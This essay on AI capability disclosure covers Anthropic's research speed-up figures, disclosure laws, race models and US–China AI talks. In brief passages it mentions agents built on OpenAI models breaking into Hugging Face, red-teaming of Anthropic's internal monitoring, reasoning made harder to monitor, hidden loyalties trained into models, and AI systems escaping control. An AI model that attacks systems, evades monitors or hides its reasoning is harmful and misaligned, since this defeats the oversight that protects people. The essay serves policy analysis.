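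These shares don't measure how much faster the research goes. If they are shares of working time and Claude finishes its 26% instantly, the other 74% still takes as long as before, so the research goes 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest steps limit the gain from speeding up the others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic had already met this problem because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

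The gain could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work it doesn't lead. If the 26% went ten times as fast, another 64% went 1.8 times as fast and the last 10% stayed the same, the research as a whole would go about 2.1 times as fast. The published shares alone don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Other evidence also leaves wide uncertainty about how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a fourfold average productivity gain that Anthropic reported among staff using Mythos Preview. But people may misjudge their own productivity, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind rarely produce well-calibrated answers. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but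 not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

In November METR published a study based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's August statement, because faster research is only one way to improve models faster.

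The published version left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the speed-up could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

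McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide the mechanism, but outsiders need to know about the bottlenecks to predict the pace. A government that learns that Anthropic has doubled its pace, but not what might limit it, could overestimate future progress, as the Admiralty overestimated what German shipyards would build in 1909.

Publishing figures only for released models can cause the opposite error. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that a reader who looked only at public models could explain the recent data as a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. That explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He says the study led many people to expect rapid self-improvement sooner, though he thinks they should already have done so.

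### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Looking advanced helps a developer attract investors and customers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its figures on Claude's work. In June it had announced that Claude wrote 80% of its code and, in the same paper, called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. The 80% figure could help it sell Claude to programmers, but the call for a mechanism could bring regulation that would cost it money, so it is hard to tell from Anthropic's interests alone whether it would exaggerate.

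Developers also have reasons to make a model look less capable. A high score on a capability test can oblige a company to add safeguards under its own policy, alarm the public or strengthen the case for new laws. Companies can avoid this by testing little or publishing late. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. For weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested its model, though neither case proves that a company was hiding something dangerous.

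Independent testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says they checked it only for confidential material and that their review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers of a favourable evaluation published under such terms can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have appeared.

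A statement is more believable if the company loses something by making it. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, the top level for cyber risk in its safety policy, and limited access to the model's most powerful cyber functions. A company that only wanted to impress customers would have been reluctant to withhold part of its product from most of them. But the restriction could also work as advertising, by suggesting that the product was too powerful to sell freely.

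Threshold declarations are also imprecise. A month earlier, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and the declaration did not show how far past the threshold the model was. Companies also set and interpret their own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November study together with Anthropic's safety policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own assessment in the following weeks.

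### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The model had a clear lead on every test except one of knowledge across many languages, where its score of 92.7 fell within the range for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Anthropic also reported a large advance in cyber capabilities and said the model would "reshape cybersecurity".

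The announcement told rivals that such a model existed and roughly what it could do, though they could not test it themselves. It resembled a weapons demonstration in some ways, but Anthropic also had a commercial audience. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, the next day, which was far too soon to be a reaction. Anyone looking for evidence of an arms race in release dates therefore has to allow for projects that were already under way.

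The effect on governments is harder to trace. By November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed those steps. China's agreement to talk is consistent with concern about models like Mythos. But the two governments acted five months after the announcement, and in the meantime OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hotline plan therefore doesn't establish that publishing the Mythos results made either government more cautious. If China also responded by speeding up its own research, it would have had little reason to say so.

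The American reaction that September also had several causes. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. He was responding to Amodei's call for a slowdown, published days before Anthropic released the 26% figure. Later that month, his administration and several AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord. Amodei says it encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's plan to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

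### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a capability can help criminals as well as rival states. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose a test of whether a piece of AI research will do more to cause misuse or prevent it.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

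The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

Suppose ten groups want to exploit a weakness, and six will discover it without help. Publishing the weakness would let two of the other four use it, raising the number of attackers to eight. If defenders then fix a share f of the vulnerable systems, the harm is proportional to 8(1 − f), compared with 6 if nobody publishes. Publication therefore reduces harm if f is above 25%. With 60% of systems fixed, the harm falls to 3.2, but with 10% fixed it rises to 7.2.

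Software flaws often pass this test, because a company can write a fix in weeks and send it out online. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. AI is often used to exploit social habits, which are harder still to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does net harm more often in AI than in computer security.

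Their test concerns research, but it can be adapted to capability figures. A score gives attackers no code or method, so it mostly helps them by showing that an attack is possible. It also warns defenders, which is most useful if they didn't already expect the danger and can act on it. A general statement about a model's hacking ability therefore passes the test more easily than details of the flaws the model found, at least until the owners of the affected software have fixed them.

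The test does not account for military instability or the wider benefits of open science. A figure could pass the test because it helps defenders against criminals, but publishing it could still lead a rival government to race.

### Models that only the developer uses

A developer may use a model for months before the public hears of it. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models by the work they do, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining the developer's own systems. The definition includes models that customers can also use. The paper recommends that developers disclose four types of information:

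- Capabilities, including scores on a few relevant tests, how the model differs from public ones, and the share of computing that goes to internal models.
- Uses, including how long a model works without human direction and how much of its work on training systems an expert reviews.
- Safety measures, including whether the developer has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
- Governance, including which uses the developer forbids and who has access.

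Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of a model changed significantly.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these disclosures could help competitors. A company's figures might reveal a new training run long before the model is released, and disclosing a sudden shift of computing towards internal research could lead others to speed up. They propose giving the public general summaries, sometimes after a short delay, while regulators and trusted outside reviewers would get sensitive figures in confidence.

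This hides a company's methods better than it hides its pace of development. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing computing figures in a normalised form that hides the amounts. But a company that reported an increase from 20% to 40% in the share of computing it uses internally would still reveal a change in direction, much as Sir Kingsley Wood revealed that fighter output had doubled without giving the number of fighters. If that change would make competitors race, the company should tell only the regulator, as the paper recommends for such cases. This avoids alarming competitors, but it also means the company can't reassure them.

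The reports would also be hard to check. A misleading report can embarrass a developer later only if someone outside the company can discover the truth, so Charnock and colleagues are too optimistic when they think that this risk leaves developers with only weak incentives to mislead. Giving outside researchers access to a company's systems works better. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new weaknesses that a written description might never have revealed.

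*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) recommends that developers tell government safety institutes about early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as internal tests find them. The institutes could classify the information if necessary. Developers have often published much later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its safety report almost three months afterwards.

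### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules on what the largest AI developers must disclose.

| Law | What developers must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | How they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | The public |
| | Quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
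| | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State or other public authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | How they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | The public |
| | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The state, in confidence |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notice that a model has high-impact capabilities, within two weeks | The European Commission |
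| | Reports on each model, including its use in developing other models | The Commission's AI Office |
| | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and national authorities |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what information about internal models developers must disclose or make public. A developer can therefore obey the rules without publishing a figure like Anthropic's 26%. Anthropic has suggested that other companies publish comparable figures, but according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, there is no standard method for producing them.

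The US federal government has moved away from compulsory reporting. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the September 2026 accord is voluntary.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that new legislation require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. He also wanted the legislation to pace AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. A speed limit would need an agreed measure of speed. If the law let developers go no more than twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would not establish whether Anthropic had broken it, because the range includes speeds both below and above the limit.

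## What rival states should tell each other about AI progress

Two states racing to build powerful AI might each relax if they learned that one was far ahead, but they might cut corners to win if they learned that they were nearly level. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this problem.

In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

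### How much safety a lead allows

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can draw level by choosing s − D, and can win by going slightly lower. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the laggard, and losing is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore accepts defeat as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D / e.

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is the smaller of D/e and 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. If e is 0.5, increasing the lead D from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the chosen safety from 0.2 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%.

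A team that knows only its own capability can't respond to a close rival. It takes risks when it is weak, because it is probably behind. In the two-team case its safety is x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where x is its capability. But a weak team that takes risks wins only if the other team is weak too.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, so a higher μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

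| e | μ | Risk if neither knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The paper's abstract claims that danger rises the more teams know, but the top row is an exception, as the paper later acknowledges. With e at 0.5, sharing capabilities reduces the risk until μ reaches about 1.67 and increases it after that. When skill matters a lot, two weak teams rarely meet, but two teams of similar strength meet more often.

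Not knowing one's own capability looks safest, but governments can't choose that now. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to that state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Developers now know a good deal about what their models can do, so governments can choose only between the last two columns.

### Luck, and what it does to the case for disclosure

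The higher score always wins in that model, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the assumptions but let the weaker state win sometimes. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

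In a race that isn't decisive, cutting safety barely improves a state's chances of winning, so states do little of it. Publishing capabilities then reduces risk, because a state that learns it is far behind has even less reason to cut safety. In a decisive race, two states that learn they are close both cut safety sharply. In the paper's main numerical example (e = 0.9, μ = 1.44), public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once m exceeds 6.

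That value isn't extreme, but the harm from openness may be small. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a 49% risk of disaster at the same values of e and μ whether capabilities are public or private. In both models, hostility makes races more dangerous, so a government may gain more by reducing it than by changing what it publishes.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the race was close, and President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, sped it up. The United States launched its first satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. Eisenhower's response fits the warning they draw from their model about publicity between near-equals.

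Their missile gap example is less convincing. They argue that the United States raced because it thought it was behind, and that credible Soviet figures might have prevented this. That may be true, but states in the model know the range of capabilities a rival might have, and American officials badly misjudged that range. The example is better evidence against leaving a rival to guess than it is for the model.

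The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and was spending heavily and keeping results secret. States may therefore find it easiest to agree on disclosure early, before they know how much they stand to lose by it.

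AI development is probably past that early stage. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and researchers expect rapid progress, and both conditions now hold for frontier AI. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which looks much less likely in late 2026. The models therefore give close rivals some reason to be cautious about exchanging capability figures. But they treat each side's information as given and leave out sabotage, agreements and lying.

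Agreements could change the result. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Publishing a test score, by contrast, does not require rivals to give up anything. When the prize is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

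### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argued that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect them to use what they know about its project to sabotage it. Their methods would range from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

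The threat works only if each state can tell when another is making a dangerous bid. Later that year, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that states can't see AI progress reliably enough. Satellites can find large data centres, as Epoch AI's work shows, but they can't detect a better algorithm. From outside, a company that uses AI to automate its research may look like one that is serving more customers.

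Poor visibility into rivals' AI projects could lead states to attack projects that threaten nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival makes a dangerous bid in 5% of years. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80% of those years, but also in 10% of ordinary years. Over a century they would raise about 4 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30% of alarms would be correct. If exchanging information reduced false alarms to 1% of ordinary years, about 81% would be correct, even though the agencies were no better at detecting real bids.

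Sabotage is also cheaper than invasion, which makes these mistakes more likely. In Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, states that aren't arming are attacked more often when attacks are cheaper. Preventing false alarms may also require a state to reveal where its computers are and what it uses them for, which would help a saboteur.

Sabotage-based deterrence needs some openness but gives each state a reason to avoid it. A state could still disclose its test results and broad research plans without revealing the layout of its data centres, though a suspicious rival might not believe what it disclosed.

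### Publishing almost all AI research

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a much more open arrangement in July 2026. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI and limit the pace of its development. Each government could see how the other was using its compute. The group also recommends publishing nearly all AI research as it happens, including algorithms, code and training runs.

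Some things would stay secret, especially model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To protect them, research data centres could send out only about one megabyte a second, and a copy of everything they sent would be public. If a model's weights filled five terabytes, a thief using the whole connection would need about 58 days to copy them.

The group favors openness mainly because it would improve decisions. A regulator judging whether a new model is safe currently depends on employees of the company that built it, who have a large interest in the answer. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes. More people could also work on making AI safe, and a company would find it harder to train hidden loyalties into a model that governments later relied on.

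Publication would also weaken the motive for racing. Many researchers want models to reason in ordinary language so that people can monitor it. But each company may want to develop a less readable method for fear that a competitor will do so first. If everyone could see and copy such a method at once, developing it would bring little advantage.

Ajeya Cotra of METR supports the idea because of her experience with the alternative. When METR assessed the risk from several companies' models, it had to choose its questions in advance and connect each one to a particular danger, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When more people saw the material, they raised considerations the group had missed.

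Cotra doesn't expect governments to adopt the full plan soon. The plan would destroy very valuable trade secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, so she expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. METR does that kind of auditing, so she knows its limits directly but also has a stake in its future.

The most serious objection to publishing AI methods is that a secret project could use them. Suppose a covert project has 5% as much compute as the open ones and its own methods are a tenth as efficient, giving it 0.5% of their effective computing power. Copying the published methods would raise this tenfold, but only to 5%. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much compute a government can hide.

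Keeping the methods secret would be hard anyway. The AI Futures Project guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its preferred plan of full publication. It guesses 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary and released only approved reports, because they could still carry ideas out in their heads, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with the outside. The group calls these estimates very rough and says it lacks security expertise. If they are about right, full publication would give away only 20 percentage points more of the progress than releasing approved reports.

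Publishing methods could also make a race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose lead falls from 0.4 to 0.1 can maintain safety of 0.8 only if enmity between the teams (e) falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Plan A tries to reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, and it doesn't let each team choose its own level of safety. The joint rules and the means of enforcing them must therefore come before publication, because a government that published its research without an agreement would lose its lead without getting its rival to show restraint.

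The group also admits that companies might avoid research that could make their models look bad, since they couldn't hide the results, and that leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the plan.

### Protecting a lead instead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two months before Plan A, recommends keeping China well behind. It calls for tighter controls on advanced chips and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic thinks these measures might give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. It estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead.

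Anthropic gives a safety argument as well as a military one. It says that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks that talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States had a large lead. To show that less cautious developers are in pursuit, it cites a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. The other ten may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders have little reason for confidence.

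The condition s ≤ D/e supports part of this argument, since a larger lead (D) allows more safety (s). But e describes the laggard. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to use its lead to dominate them, they will take greater risks to avoid losing. If doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 also raises e from 0.5 to 1, the leader's maximum safety stays at 0.4.

A state that protects its lead in AI also has to give rivals some reassurance about how it would use that lead. Anthropic stresses that democracies should set the rules for AI, which may reassure American allies more than Beijing. It reports that one Chinese cybersecurity analyst, reacting to Mythos Preview, compared China to a swordsman facing an automatic Gatling gun. One analyst doesn't speak for a government, but the reaction is closer to the alarm that the spiral model predicts than to calm acceptance. *Don't Bet the Future on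 Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that one country's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another.

The leader also has to know it is ahead before it can risk slowing down. Anthropic says Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models private. If so, Americans will find the gap harder to measure, and they may race against a rival that is further behind than they think.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to scrutinize its argument. Its disagreement with the AI Futures Project is still real. Anthropic is mainly worried that an authoritarian government will catch up, while the AI Futures Project is more worried that governments will regulate AI badly because they and the public know too little about it. A reader who thinks the leading developers would use extra time well has more reason to support protecting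 their lead.

### What AI inspectors would need to see

An agreement to limit AI would face the same trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Inspectors can count chips without learning much about algorithms, but they may need records of what the chips ran to tell whether they were used to train a new model or serve customers.

Plan A deals with part of this problem by separating data centres into two kinds. Some would run only approved models, so inspectors would check that nothing but those models' output left the site. Research and training would happen elsewhere, under much closer monitoring. This would confine the worst of the trade-off to the research sites, but developers could no longer switch chips freely between uses.

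A complete ban on large-scale AI research is the agreement governments are least likely to want, but it may be the easiest to check. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments could enforce a ban through declarations of compute and physical inspections, without access to each other's code. A speed limit on research would need more intrusive inspection, because inspectors would have to judge whether a particular experiment went too far.

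States could share some information without any such agreement. The table compares the main possibilities.

| What a state tells its rival | How it could reduce danger | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One of its AI systems has escaped control | Helps the rival tell an accident from an attack | Reveals weak security |
| Methods for testing and controlling models | The rival can make its own models safer | Some also make models more capable |
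| Size and location of data centres | Helps the rival check a limit on compute | Helps saboteurs choose targets |
| Test results for unreleased models | Corrects a large overestimate | May reveal a close race |
| Training methods and code | Helps the rival check a limit on research | Gives away the lead |

Rival states have the strongest reason to share warnings about accidents. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. If a similar group attacked a Chinese data centre, Beijing might take it for American sabotage, especially if it already expected sabotage. A prompt warning would cause the United States some embarrassment but could prevent retaliation.

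Safety methods are also worth sharing, and adapting the race model shows why. Suppose a new method halves the performance that a team gives up for each unit of safety. The laggard must now accept safety of s − 2D to draw level, so the leader can maintain safety of up to 2D/e. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 with no change in the lead. The benefit is smaller if the method also helps the laggard catch up, which it might do by making models better at following instructions.

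Governments should be more careful with test results for unreleased models. Companies already publish scores for released ones, so a rival can estimate what the gap was a few months earlier. Sharing private results as well would help most if the rival was greatly overestimating the other side's capabilities. If the two sides were nearly level, sharing them could encourage both to speed up.

### The US–China dialogue by December 2026

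The United States and China are concentrating on accidents and testing. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, during trade talks in New York, the two countries held the first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as its leaders. China's commerce ministry confirmed the exchange on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

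President Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and their governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and plans for another exchange by the end of November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except in what they call the dialogue. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what the two sides would tell each other.

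The US and Chinese governments would first have to learn about AI incidents themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each would need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. California usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which would be far too slow to stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

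In a speech reported by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) on 11 November, Bessent said that the United States and China were establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before leaving for China, he said the two countries would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen.

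Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Even a written promise would be hard to verify, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether a person approved an attack or a machine launched it.

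By the start of December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working or published a definition of the incidents it would cover. They may count the Shenzhen talks as the exchange they had promised for November. Neither has publicly committed to disclosing its compute, its unreleased models or the pace of its research.

Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Four days later Bessent said American developers needed to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to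 the most that US-China relations would allow. An incident channel is compatible with that rivalry because a government can report an accident without revealing how its best models work.
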